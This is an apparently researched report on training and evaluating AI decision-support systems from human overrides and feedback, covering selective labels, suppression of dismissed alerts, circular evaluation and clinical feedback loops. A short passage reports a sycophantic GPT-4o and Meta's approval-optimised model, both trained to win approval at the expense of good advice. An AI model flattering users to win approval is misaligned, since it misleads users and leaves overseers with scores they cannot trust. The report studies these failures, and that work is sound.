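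Other researchers had already given each judge a separate reliability score. A 2026 statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the idea to at least 2020 and notes as a weakness that a single number per person stays the same in every context. Singh and colleagues' scores improve on this because they can differ between heart failure and diabetes and change as a clinician gains experience.

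Experiments suggest that a system can often rank people by reliability without an answer key, but that this is harder when they choose between only two options. *REALM* (2026) tested a method for doing this on annotators whose true reliability was known. The method ranked them correctly in all 15 tests. On tasks with more than two options, it scored the reliable annotator between 0.81 and 0.99, close to the true value of 0.9. On a task with two options, that score fell to 0.28.

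Accepting or rejecting a recommendation is also a choice between two options. If the 15 skilled clinicians had a score of 0.28 and the other 35 stayed at 0.2, the drug would lose the vote by 5.7 to 10.5, even with the lower value of $b_0$. Recording what clinicians did instead might help, because it would allow more than two possible responses.

Weighting by skill also strengthens any mistake the skilled clinicians share. Singh and colleagues call this amplification bias and say engineers can detect it only by comparing the system with something external, such as guidelines or patients' outcomes. Seniority is a particularly risky substitute for skill. In the ear disease experiment, professors made worse use of the AI than senior trainees did, but weighting by rank would have given the professors the most influence.

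The framework also addresses the problem more directly by helping the 35 clinicians use the drug. When the system recommends it to a nurse practitioner who has never started a patient on it, the system adds the patient's kidney function and potassium, confirms that both are in the safe range, and gives a starting dose and a day for repeating the blood test. If this works, more patients get the drug and there are fewer misleading overrides to correct for. The repair to the sepsis warnings worked in a similar way.

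### Low skill as noise

The formula that Singh and colleagues use for clinicians' choices does not fit their own example. It puts the weight *w* inside the Bradley–Terry model, so the chance that a clinician refers the patient instead of starting the drug is

$$P(\text{refer}) = \sigma\big(w\,[R(\text{refer}) - R(\text{drug})]\big)$$

If the drug is the better choice, the difference in the brackets is negative, so the chance of a referral is below 50% for every clinician. Lower skill moves the chance closer to 50% but never above it. In the formula, less skilled clinicians choose more randomly, whereas the clinicians in the example all avoid the drug.

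Suppose the drug is worth two points more than a referral. With the lower value of $b_0$, the formula gives each of the 35 unskilled clinicians a 35% chance of referring the patient and each of the 15 skilled ones a 12% chance, for a total of about 14 referrals. Even if all 50 clinicians flipped a coin to decide, 35 or more would refer the patient only about once in 300 tries. Singh and colleagues also imagine a platform where 80% of early-career nurse practitioners override the recommendation, a rate the formula rules out if the recommendation is right.

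One possible repair is to add a term *h* for reluctance:

$$P(\text{refer}) = \sigma\big(w\,[R(\text{refer}) - R(\text{drug})] + h\big)$$

With *h* at about 2, an unskilled clinician refers the patient 80% of the time even though the drug is better. The reward is then harder to learn, because if all the clinicians at a hospital are equally reluctant, their overrides look the same as if the drug were a poor choice. The log alone can't distinguish the two explanations, so engineers would need clinicians who differ in reluctance, or data on patient outcomes.

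The weights may be useful even if the formula is wrong, because a weighted vote can give the right answer regardless of why the losing side voted as it did. But every weight is positive, so a clinician who is nearly always wrong still pulls the reward model slightly in the wrong direction. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) proposes a method for learning from several experts that, as the title suggests, can also reverse an expert's judgments. For the heart failure drug, that would mean counting an inexperienced clinician's referral as evidence for the drug. This seems reckless for individual patients, since some of them do need a cardiologist.

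### After the system stops showing it

Once the system stops recommending the drug, clinicians can no longer accept or reject the recommendation. This is an extreme case of *selective feedback*, which exists only for outputs that the system showed and the operator commented on. The hospital might train all 35 clinicians to use the drug the following month, but the system would have no new acceptances to learn from.

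Showing a useless recommendation is an easier mistake to correct than dropping a correct one, because clinicians keep rejecting the useless recommendation and the evidence against it accumulates.

Singh and colleagues describe how such an error could go unnoticed. Suppose an organisation has taught its clinicians to refer few patients to cardiologists. The clinicians override recommendations to refer, so the system makes fewer of them. A small group of patients who need a cardiologist never see one, and when they get worse, their records show an ordinary decline, with nothing linking it to the missing recommendation. Meanwhile, the system appears to be working by all the usual measures: the override rate is low, the reward model predicts clinicians' choices well, and the skill estimates have stabilised.

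Statisticians call the general difficulty the selective labels problem, which *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) formalized. A label is the outcome a model needs to learn from, and in bail cases it is missing for every defendant the judge detains. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes the core problem as having to evaluate a new system with data collected under the old one.

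The 2017 paper proposes a partial solution called contraction, which relies on differences between decision-makers. Suppose one judge releases 90% of defendants and another, who sees similar cases, releases 80%. Researchers start with the defendants the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are known. They remove those an algorithm rates as riskiest until the remaining group equals 80% of that judge's caseload, then compare its misconduct with that of the defendants the stricter judge released. A hospital could do something similar if some of its departments still received the recommendation. If the system has dropped it everywhere, no department can provide the outcomes needed for the comparison.

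A court cannot observe whether a detained defendant would have missed a hearing, but a hospital will still have outcomes for some patients who take a drug that no system recommended, because doctors can start it themselves. However, these will mostly be patients of confident, experienced doctors, and they may differ from the patients whom the other 35 clinicians would have treated.

Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, prove that a learner can get permanently stuck in this way. Their learner acts only on cases whose estimated value is above a cut-off, gets results only for those cases, and updates its estimates after each round. (An older name for this kind of problem is "apple tasting", because you can only find out whether an apple is good by biting it.) The paper considers a group of cases whose true value is slightly above the cut-off,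 and about which other cases provide no information.

Suppose the system has results for 25 patients of an unusual type. On average, a treatment helps such patients by 0.1 more than the cut-off requires, but individual results vary with a standard deviation of 1. The average of 25 results then has a standard error of 0.2, so there is about a 31% chance that it falls below the cut-off through bad luck. If it does, the system stops recommending the treatment to these patients, gets no more results for them, and never corrects the estimate, however much data it collects about other patients. The total loss grows for as long as the system runs.

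Retraining can even make a model more extreme. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example of a one-parameter model that gets outcomes only for the cases it accepts. Those cases all turn out well, so each retraining pushes the parameter to the highest value allowed. An override log has a similar gap if it retains only the recommendations clinicians like.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their skill weights do not prevent this. A later section covers the main remedy, which is to show some suppressed recommendations again.

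### Learning which alerts people dismiss

Some hospitals use dismissals to decide which alerts to remove. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) analysed nearly 3 million alerts that clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center received in 2019 and 2020. Clinicians accepted 12.3% of them. The researchers trained several models to predict whether a clinician would accept an alert, using 2,689 facts available before it appeared, such as the patient's diagnoses and the clinician's department. The best model had an AUC of 0.919.

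Despite the high AUC, hiding every alert that the model predicted clinicians would dismiss would have been a mistake. At the cut-off used for the published results, the model identified only 44% of the alerts that clinicians accepted, so the other 56% would have been hidden too.

Liu and colleagues were more careful. They used the models to produce readable rules about when clinicians were unlikely to accept an alert, and turned these into suggestions, such as not showing a breast cancer screening reminder for patients in hospice care. They kept a suggestion only if clinicians had dismissed more than 98% of the alerts it would remove and it passed several other statistical tests, which left 1,727 suggestions.

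The researchers then checked which suggestions had human support. Seventy-six matched changes the hospital had already made, fully or in part, and clinicians endorsed another 20 in interviews. These 96 suggestions would have removed 278,807 alerts, or 9.3% of the total. The remaining suggestions were not all bad, since 425 of the 1,727 concerned alerts that the hospital had since retired.

Two alerts account for about 92% of that reduction. One reminded staff to mark a patient as having arrived in bed, and the other asked them to finish reviewing a patient's home medicines. The reduction therefore mostly concerns paperwork and gives little evidence of whether the method can safely remove treatment advice.

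The interviews show why human review was necessary. Clinicians had dismissed nearly all the alerts covered by each of the following suggestions:

| Alert | Suggestion | What the hospital or its clinicians decided |
|---|---|---|
| Certain painkillers are unsafe in pregnancy | Hide it in the ward for women who have just given birth | The hospital had already made this change |
| Use genetic data to set the first dose of warfarin, a blood thinner | Hide it at visits to the anticoagulation clinic | Correct, because almost none of those patients are new to warfarin |
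| Offer naloxone to a patient at risk of an opioid overdose | Hide it when the patient only needs a refill | Opinions differed, and the hospital kept the alert because of a state law |
| Record a child's weight | Hide it from nurses at one hospital that mainly treats adults | Wrong, because the nurses may need more training |
| A patient has screened positive for suicidal thoughts | Hide it from staff in one psychiatric department | Wrong, because the department has no bearing on whether the alert is appropriate |

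The last two are similar to the heart failure example. Staff kept dismissing alerts that the reviewers considered appropriate, and the reviewers wanted to train the staff rather than remove the alerts. The reviewers could not have told the suicide alert and the painkiller alert apart using the statistics alone.

Human support for a suggestion does not show that it is safe. When a suggestion matches an earlier change, the hospital's experts had reached the same conclusion, perhaps because they had also noticed how often people dismissed the alert. Vanderbilt University Medical Center announced that the 96 changes would reduce interruptions "while maintaining patient safety", but Liu and colleagues list the effect on patients as unknown.

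In an earlier study, Liu and colleagues built a model that could hide 54.1% of medication alerts. Clinicians would have accepted only 430 of the hidden alerts, or about one in 690. Liu and colleagues now suggest automating more of the process: software vendors would let staff approve a suggested change to an alert, and the system would then make the change automatically.

The figure of 430 excludes alerts that clinicians wrongly dismissed. A model trained on dismissals treats those alerts as safe to hide. In some of the drug-alert studies described earlier, reviewers judged fewer than a fifth of overrides appropriate, so the number of good alerts hidden could be far larger than 430.

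### Code checks that programmers reject

Google has a similar policy for the programs that check its engineers' code for mistakes. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes the process as of January 2018. When a program finds a possible problem, a human reviewer can click "Please fix", and either the reviewer or the code's author can click "Not useful". If a program's ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks goes above 10%, the team that runs the system disables the program until its owners improve it. The team has rarely had to disable one permanently.

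Google's engineers deliberately count some correct warnings as failures. They define an "effective false positive" as a warning after which the programmer takes no positive action. This includes a warning about a real fault when the programmer doesn't understand the explanation. The engineers reason that even an accurate warning does no good if nobody acts on it.

One check shows how this measure can go wrong and how Google avoided the problem. The check warned programmers when they passed too many values to a particular text-formatting function. About once a week, somebody clicked "Not useful" and reported that the warning was wrong because the number of values matched the number of placeholders. The warning was right every time, because the function accepted only one kind of placeholder and the programmers were using others. The team rewrote the message to include this explanation, and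 the complaints stopped.

The team could discover this because each "Not useful" click files a report with the check's owners. If the system had only counted clicks, the team would have seen evidence every week against a check that had made no mistakes.

Google also found that letting programmers hide warnings for themselves can conceal faults in the checking tools. According to Google's book chapter on these tools, programmers could once suppress the results of individual checks. When the company removed this option, programmers immediately complained, and their complaints led the team to real errors. One C++ check had been running on files in a different language and giving useless results. Programmers had little reason to report the check while they could silence it.

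Google later added AutoCommenter, a language model that comments on code departing from the company's guidelines. Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review*, explain that they wanted programmers to trust it, so at first they showed only comments with a model confidence of at least 0.98. About 80% of the several hundred predictions they examined below that level were correct. They replaced the single cut-off with a separate one for each guideline.

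Programmers found 54% of the rated comments useful. The team asked 15 other programmers to rate about 370 of these comments and used the ratings to identify 17 guidelines whose comments were hard to act on. Removing comments about those guidelines raised the useful share to 66%. To raise it that much, the team must have removed at least 18% of the rated comments, and more if any of the removed comments were useful.

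Some of the unpopular comments were wrong, and others were correct but trivial, such as those pointing out a missing full stop. In other cases the code did break a guideline, but the linked page was so long and dense that programmers could not see the connection. Explaining such comments more clearly is better than suppressing them, and the team rewrote the summaries for the guidelines that came up most often.

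Programmers rated only about 10% of AutoCommenter's comments during code review, so even the 54% is based on a small and probably unrepresentative sample. Vijayvergiya and colleagues also say that finding as many violations as possible was not their main aim. That is reasonable for a tool that checks coding style, where a missed comment usually does little harm, but a missed drug recommendation can do much more.

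### Protecting attention

Removing unpopular alerts can still be reasonable, because clinicians have limited attention and an alert they dismiss without reading helps nobody. If removing useless alerts gets clinicians to read the others, patients may be better off even if a few good alerts disappear too.

The best evidence for this comes from intensive care. *The effect of computerised decision support alerts* (2024) reports a randomised trial in which intensive care units switched at different times to showing doctors only the drug interaction alerts that mattered most there. According to the review *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, the trial included 9,887 patients, and the number of high-risk drug combinations they received fell by 12–14%. Patients also spent less time in intensive care, and staff properly monitored more of the high-risk combinations they gave.

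This trial measured what patients received, which is much more convincing than a fall in the number of alerts. But it kept the alerts with high clinical relevance and did not test removing alerts based on how often doctors dismissed them. It therefore supports having fewer alerts, but not using dismissals to choose which ones to remove.

Observational evidence on attention is more mixed. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, and were also less likely to accept reminders when more of them were repeats. The study compared different clinicians, so other differences between them may explain part of the effect.

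Ancker and colleagues did not find that clinicians gradually stopped responding to new reminders. They also cite an influential review that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. Clinicians in their own study accepted so few drug alerts (under 1%) that the data could hardly show a further decline.

Their results do suggest that removing some repeat reminders would be a fairly safe place to start. About a quarter of the reminders were repeats to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. With fewer repeats, clinicians would be interrupted less and would still have at least one chance to act on each reminder. Some repeats are necessary, for instance when a patient's test results have changed.

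Hiding alerts is worthwhile if clinicians then act on enough of the remaining important ones to more than make up for any hidden by mistake. Suppose that 10 of every 100 alerts are important and clinicians act on 20% of those, so two patients benefit. A hospital hides 50 alerts, including two important ones by mistake. Clinicians would now need to act on 25% of the eight important alerts that remain to help the same number of patients. If they act on 40%, about three patients benefit instead of two.

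However, hiding alerts may harm different patients than inattention does. Inattentive clinicians might still notice any of the 10 important alerts. If the hospital has hidden every alert of a certain type, clinicians will never see the ones that some patients depend on, and the dismissal rate will look better than before.

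## Testing a system against the people who trained it

A hospital has retrained its drug recommendation system on its pharmacists' overrides and wants to know whether the new version is better. The easiest test is to show the pharmacists some recommendations and count how many they agree with, but this test can't reveal a mistake that the pharmacists taught the system. Testing a system against judgments from the people who trained it, or against the same kind of judgment it was trained on, is called *circular evaluation*.

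### How the score can rise while accuracy falls

The argument starts from the premise that *overseers*, the people whose judgments train, correct or test a system, share some errors. For example, the pharmacists at one hospital may all use the same outdated cut-off. Training moves the system towards the overseers' judgments, including the wrong ones, and the test then scores the system by how often it agrees with the overseers. The system can therefore raise its score by adopting their errors. If it used to be right about those cases, its accuracy falls.

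Suppose there are 100 cases, each with a yes-or-no answer, and the overseers are wrong about 20 of them. An early version of the system is right about 75 of the 80 cases the overseers get right and 15 of the 20 they get wrong, for a total of 90. On the remaining 5 of those 20, the system and the overseers are both wrong, so they give the same answer. Engineers then train the system until it copies the overseers exactly.

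| Version | Cases it gets right | Cases on which it agrees with the overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 90 | 75 + 5 = 80 |
| Copy of the overseers | 80 | 100 |

The score has risen by 20 points and the accuracy has fallen by 10.

How far the score can mislead depends on how often the overseers are wrong. Let *e* be the share of cases they get wrong, and *v* the share of those cases that the system gets right. Accuracy and agreement both count the cases where the system and the overseers are right. They differ only where the overseers are wrong, because accuracy counts the system's right answers there and agreement counts its wrong ones:

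$$\text{accuracy} - \text{agreement} = e v - e(1-v) = e(2v-1)$$

Agreement understates accuracy by 10 percentage points for the early version, where *v* is 75%, and overstates it by 20 points for the copy, where *v* is zero. The gap can never exceed *e*, so if pharmacists are wrong about only 2% of cases, agreement is always within two points of accuracy and the circularity hardly matters.

The argument also applies only when the system can learn the overseers' errors. If a pharmacist slips at random at the end of a long shift, nothing in the patient data predicts the slip, so training can't easily reproduce it. A weak system also improves by copying its overseers. If it guesses, it gets about 50 of the 100 cases right, and copying raises that to 80. Agreement with the overseers becomes a poor guide once the system is better than they are at some of the cases they get wrong. In the ear disease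 experiment described earlier, the AI was right 95% of the time, compared with 79% for professors working alone. Training that AI to copy the professors would probably have made it worse, but a test against the same professors would have shown an improvement.

### Airbnb's agents as teachers and examiners

Circular evaluation takes four main forms:

- The same people label the training data and the test data.
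- The measure of success is the acceptance rate.
- A judge model, trained on the overseers' judgments, takes their place in the test.
- Using the system has changed the overseers, so their judgments are no longer independent of it.

Airbnb's evaluation of its retrained customer support system includes the first three. Zhao and colleagues trained on the earliest 90% of the support agents' annotations and tested on the latest 10%, so the test cases were new, but the labels came from the same pool of 40 agents. The other measures also depended on agents' opinions or on models of those opinions.

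| Measure | What set the standard |
|---|---|
| Relevant documents found | Agents' labels of which documents were relevant |
| Citations | The documents that people had cited |
| Correctness of the reply | Agents' review of facts and policy |
| Helpfulness of the reply | Two automated judges checked against experts' preferences |
| Preferred reply | Agents' choices between two drafts |
| Adoption | Agents' decisions to use a draft |

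Suppose the company has replaced its refund policy, but many of the agents think the old one still applies. They label the old policy as relevant, prefer drafts that cite it and send those drafts to customers. Every measure in the table could improve as the system learns the old policy.

The version trained on live feedback also had an advantage over the version trained on older offline annotations, because the test consisted of live feedback. Some of its lead may come from learning how agents label things in the live tool. The live labels may also have been better. Reviewers who could not see the agents' labels checked whether the labels fitted what the agents had told customers. For document relevance, they found agreement in 92.3% of live cases and 43.6% of offline ones. This check is useful for catching carelessness, but it can't catch the refund mistake, because an agent who labels the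 old policy as relevant and then quotes it to a customer is being consistent.

Zhao and colleagues also treat improvements in the model's performance as a sign that the annotations are good. This reasoning is circular too, because they measure performance mostly against those annotations.

The helpfulness score combines a small language model trained on people's preferences with GPT-4's answers to seven yes-or-no prompts. Each of these two judges agrees with experts such as support agents about 80% of the time. That figure measures how well the judges imitate the experts, but we can infer little from it about how often the judges are right. If the experts are right about 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases and a judge agrees with them on 80, the judge could be right about as few as 60, if the experts were right in all 20 cases where they disagree, or as many as 100, if the experts were wrong in all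 20.

To justify using another language model to check annotations, the company reports a correlation above 0.90 between the model's assessments and those of human reviewers. The eight pairs of averages in the paper's appendix, for four annotation steps under two conditions, give a correlation of 0.90. This shows that the two sets of assessments tended to agree on which steps were difficult, but not that the model and the reviewers flagged the same annotations.

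### Acceptance as the examination

OpenAI relied partly on users' approval in an A/B test when it released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Training had already pushed the model towards winning that approval, so the test showed that users liked it but was weak evidence that it gave good advice. The expert testers who had doubts were judging the model by a different standard.

Meta's experiment with hearts shows the value of a second standard. The training had succeeded as measured by both predicted and actual hearts. The decline appeared only in the helpfulness and safety scores, which Meta had not built to predict hearts.

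Unell and colleagues at Stanford built a model to predict whether clinicians would reject a chatbot's answer. They retrained it every week on clinicians' ratings and tested it on the following week's. Later rejections are the right standard for that prediction, but the test would become circular if the hospital treated predicted acceptance as a measure of whether the chatbot's answers were correct. That measure would also reflect some clinicians' opinions more than others', because registered nurses rated the chatbot much more readily than residents, who used it often but left few ratings.

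### Overseers who have used the system

Even people who had no part in training a system may stop being independent judges of it once they have worked with it. In the ear disease experiment, the doctors' first diagnoses matched the AI's in 62% of cases. After they saw the AI's answers and changed many of their own to match, agreement rose to 92%, assuming that no doctor abandoned a diagnosis that already matched the AI's.

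The AI's rate of agreement with the doctors would have risen by 30 points even though the AI had not changed. In this case the higher score was also more accurate, because most of the switches corrected doctors' mistakes. But doctors who defer to a system will also adopt some of its errors, and those switches raise the agreement rate just as much.

Long use of an AI system may also weaken people's skills. In a 2025 study of four endoscopy centres in Poland, Budzyń and colleagues examined how well doctors performed colonoscopies without AI before and after their centres introduced it to help find growths in the bowel. The usual measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous). The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795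 unassisted examinations (28.4%) in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after.

The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors (odds ratio 0.69). The review notes that examinations were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so a general trend, a different mix of patients or the time of year could explain some or all of the fall. The commentary *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* also advises caution. The review found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI, but Pedersen, Mori and colleagues have since taken up the question in a prospective trial (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2026).

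If the fall is real, it affects later tests of the AI as well as patients. For every 1,000 unassisted examinations, these endoscopists would find adenomas in about 60 fewer patients. If a hospital tested a new version of the AI against their findings, it would record those 60 patients as clear and would not count an error when the AI missed the same adenomas.

### Records that the system has changed

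Testing a model against patient outcomes can still reflect the overseers' opinions, because doctors act on the model's predictions and their actions affect the outcomes. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that a patient in intensive care will die. The doctor trusts it and gives palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient dies. The prediction then looks correct in the hospital's records, and retraining on them teaches the model to predict that similar patients will die.

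Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this loop with records of 31,269 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital, about 10% of which ended in death. They set the model's cut-off so that it wrongly predicted death for 20% of survivors. In each new batch of records, they changed the outcome to death for the survivors the model had predicted would die, then retrained the model and reset the cut-off. When the simulated doctors always followed the model, its false positive rate, the share of true survivors for whom it predicted death, kept rising.

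In one version of the simulation, the AUC stayed stable over 50 updates while the false positive rate climbed. The model kept patients in roughly the same order, which is all the AUC measures, but moved more and more survivors above the cut-off. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the rise in false positives.

The researchers could see the damage because they kept a set of unaltered records for testing, but a hospital would have only the altered ones. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients would die without the model. The model predicts death for 80 of those 100 and for 180 of the 900 who would have lived. In the worst case, all 180 die because doctors believed the prediction.

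| Measure | Without the model's influence | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths that the model predicted | 80 of 100 (80%) | 260 of 280 (93%) |
| Survivors for whom it predicted death | 180 of 900 (20%) | 0 of 720 (0%) |

The model has caused 180 deaths, and its records are nearly perfect.

Real doctors would not follow a model every time. In the simulation, the false positive rate rose more slowly when doctors sometimes used their own judgment, and the doctors' own false positive rate mattered much less than the model's. Letting doctors' trust fall as the model's errors increased helped with one type of model but not another. The second model's cut-off shifted, which made it look better on the old data used to set the doctors' trust. Retraining on only the most recent year of data, which earlier research had recommended for keeping up with changes in hospital records, was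 among the worst policies.

In a second paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) tested three methods for identifying the corrupted records automatically. All three were better than chance at finding random errors in a dataset about incomes. Errors that came from the model's own predictions were harder to find, and in a dataset about credit risk none of the methods did better than chance at finding them. This makes sense, because a model is unlikely to flag a label that matches its own prediction. The researchers also warn that a silent trial, in which a model makes predictions about real patients that nobody sees, can't reveal the loop. The simulation again assumed that doctors always follow the model, so it describes the worst case.

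Correct predictions can damage the records too. If a model flags a patient as at risk of dying and treatment then saves them, the records link dangerous test results with survival. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this with data on 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. They split the records into ten periods, retrained the model after each one and set its cut-off to catch 90% of deaths.

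In the Boston data, they assumed that only 5% of the model's correct warnings prevented a death. After one retraining, the model's specificity (the share of survivors it correctly identified) was 0.27, compared with 0.44 without any such effect, and its AUC was 0.74 instead of 0.82. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity fell less, from 0.60 to 0.48. They also assumed that 1% of the patients the model correctly predicted would survive then died because doctors neglected them, so prevented deaths may not explain the whole decline. The study appeared in a journal in 2023. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the loss of specificity after one retraining as 9% to 39%.

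One model can also spoil the data for another. Vaid and colleagues simulated a model that predicts kidney injury, followed by a new model that predicts death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 followed a kidney injury. When the first model's warnings changed 18 of those outcomes, the new model's specificity was 0.58 instead of 0.63. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) describes a related problem that arises when a new risk score replaces one doctors were already acting on. Some patients look safe in the data because the old score led doctors to treat them, so the new score can underestimate their risk.

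The two kinds of loop distort a test in opposite directions. The records make a model look better than it is when doctors act on its wrong predictions of death, and worse than it is when they act on its correct warnings and save patients. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulated successful interventions and found that a model's measured AUC dropped considerably although its true ability to predict had not changed. A hospital that mistook this drop for a real decline might abandon a good model.

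Evidence from a working hospital is more reassuring. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied CHARTwatch, a model that a Toronto hospital has used since 2020 to predict when patients will get worse. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts, then simulated retraining. The simulated scenario closest to the hospital's conditions was one in which 10% of correct alerts prevented harm. Any single retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, though the effect added up over time. The sample is small, but the estimate reflects how clinicians actually respond. They disagreed with 34 of the alerts, whereas the worst-case simulations assumed complete trust.

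### Skill measured by agreement

Weighting clinicians by skill can make training circular. Singh and colleagues judge skill by how well the current reward model predicts a clinician's choices, so an expert who is right when the model is wrong looks unskilled and loses influence over the next version.

Their heart failure example shows how this could go wrong. Of 50 clinicians, 15 rightly prescribe the drug and 35 refer the patient to a cardiologist. If the system starts by treating all 50 as equally skilled, referral wins by 35 to 15, and the reward model learns to score referral above the drug. It then predicts the choices of the 35 well and those of the 15 badly, so the next estimate might give the 35 a skill of 0.9 and the 15 a skill of 0.2. With the lower baseline weight used earlier (0.1), the weighted vote becomes 35 to 4.5, leaving little influence for the clinicians the method was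 meant to help.

If the system had started with correct skill estimates, the drug would have won the first vote by 15 to 10.5. The reward model would then have predicted the 15 prescribers well, confirming that they were skilled. Both results are stable, and which one the system reaches depends on its initial skill estimates.

The framework estimates skill from all of a clinician's decisions in an area of medicine. If the 15 prescribers agree with the model about nearly everything else in heart failure, they lose little influence. A clinician who is ahead of colleagues across the whole area loses the most influence. The early-career clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without much scrutiny is very easy to predict, so she could receive a high skill score.

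Singh and colleagues recognise this "circularity concern" and warn that the reward model could settle on the clinicians' shared bias. They argue that once the reward model has converged on the true values, any overrides it can't explain are "by definition" due to something else, mainly a lack of skill. That follows only if the model has found the true values, which is the point in doubt. Their safeguard is to compare the finished model with patients' outcomes, which the next section covers.

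### Answering the objection

Using new cases is a fair but partial defence against the charge of circular testing. It rules out memorised answers, which removes one source of bias when the same people label both the training and test data, or when a judge model stands in for them. It doesn't remove errors that people repeat. An agent who misunderstands the refund policy when labelling training cases in March will probably still misunderstand it when labelling test cases in April.

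Blinding reviewers to which version wrote a reply also prevents them from favouring the new one, whether or not they labelled the training data. Hiding the system's answer from reviewers prevents it from swaying them, which partly addresses the problem of changed overseers. Adam and colleagues (2022) likewise say that clinicians should record their opinion before they see a prediction. But blinding can't restore skills that reviewers have lost or undo habits they picked up over months of using the system. An ordinary acceptance rate also can't be blinded, since operators have to read a recommendation before they can accept it.

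For some qualities, the operator's judgment is the right standard. If a nurse practitioner wants a brief summary of a patient's history and finds the chatbot's version useful, its usefulness to her needs no further test. This is a good answer to the objection against acceptance rates when measuring usefulness or style, and it justifies using the same people's labels, or a judge model trained on them, for that purpose. Even if the system changes operators' taste, this does little harm when only taste is at stake.

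A single click often rates both whether an output is useful and whether it is true, which is a problem because a summary can be brief and convenient and still fail to mention a patient's pacemaker. The output is also sometimes meant for someone other than the operator. Airbnb's agents can say which draft they would rather send, but the customer is a better judge of whether its tone is annoying.

Pooling several experts' judgments can correct errors that the experts make independently. Suppose five pharmacists each judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases and get 20 wrong.

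| How their errors overlap | Cases the majority gets wrong |
|---|---|
| All errors are independent | About 6 |
| All five are wrong about the same 10 cases, and their other errors are independent | About 11 |
| All five are wrong about the same 20 cases | 20 |

In the middle row, adding more pharmacists would bring the number down towards 10 but no lower. Pooling therefore helps when the same people label the training and test data, and when engineers train a judge model on the labels, but only with errors people don't share. It does little for an acceptance rate, because usually only one operator responds to each recommendation, and every error that operator misses counts as a success. Pooling also helps less once the experts have all worked with the same system. Five pharmacists who used to make different mistakes may all have stopped checking kidney results because the system normally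 checks them.

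## Checks from outside the loop

Adding more pharmacists can't remove a mistake that all of them make. To find it, a hospital needs evidence that doesn't come from its pharmacists, such as what later happened to the patients, the opinion of an expert who has never used the system, or test cases with known answers. All of these take more work than counting acceptances, and none of them catches every mistake.

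### What happened to the patients

An *outcome check* tests a system against what later happened rather than an overseer's judgment. Singh and colleagues propose one as the safeguard for their framework. Engineers train the reward model on clinicians' choices but not on patients' outcomes. Once it stops changing, they test it on cases they had set aside. If the actions it rates higher are associated with worse outcomes, they discard it and start again with stronger initial assumptions about which clinicians are skilled.

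Leaving outcomes out of the training loses useful information but lets engineers use them as an independent test. Outcomes still affect the training indirectly, though, because Singh and colleagues feed each clinician's record of outcomes into the model that estimates skill, and skill decides how much that clinician's choices count. The test therefore needs patients whose outcomes weren't used in the skill estimates either. Repeated attempts also weaken the test. If a bad reward model has a 5% chance of passing by luck and engineers try 20 of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

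Few makers of medical AI have checked patient outcomes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial register and a publication database for every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by early December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial. Three had a study of outcomes that matter to patients, such as death, illness or readmission.

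### Overridden patients are different

To judge an override by its outcome, engineers need to know what would have happened if the clinician had accepted the recommendation. The records include only what happened after the override, and clinicians don't override recommendations at random.

Suppose a system recommends a drug to 1,000 patients, half of them mildly ill and half severely ill. The drug lowers everyone's risk of a hospital stay by five percentage points. Clinicians worry about side effects, so they mostly override the recommendation for severely ill patients.

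| Patients | Hospital stays when clinicians accepted | Hospital stays when clinicians overrode |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 20 of 400 (5%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Severely ill | 35 of 100 (35%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |
| All | 55 of 500 (11%) | 170 of 500 (34%) |

In the bottom row, the drug appears to prevent 23 hospital stays per 100 patients instead of five. If clinicians had given it mostly to severely ill patients, it would have appeared harmful, with 29% of treated patients hospitalized compared with 16% of the rest.

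Singh and colleagues say their outcome check is only as good as the correction for this problem, and they list several methods from medical statistics. One is inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for someone like them. If *A* is the treatment a patient got and *X* is what the records contain about that patient, the weight is

$$w = \frac{1}{P(A \mid X)}$$

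In the table, 80% of mildly ill patients got the drug, so each one who got it counts as 1.25 patients. Only 20% of severely ill patients got it, so each one who did counts as five. Weighting the overridden patients the same way makes both columns represent equal numbers of mild and severe cases. The rates become 20% and 25%, which gives the correct difference. Long illnesses need more complex methods because each test result affects the next dose, which then affects the next result.

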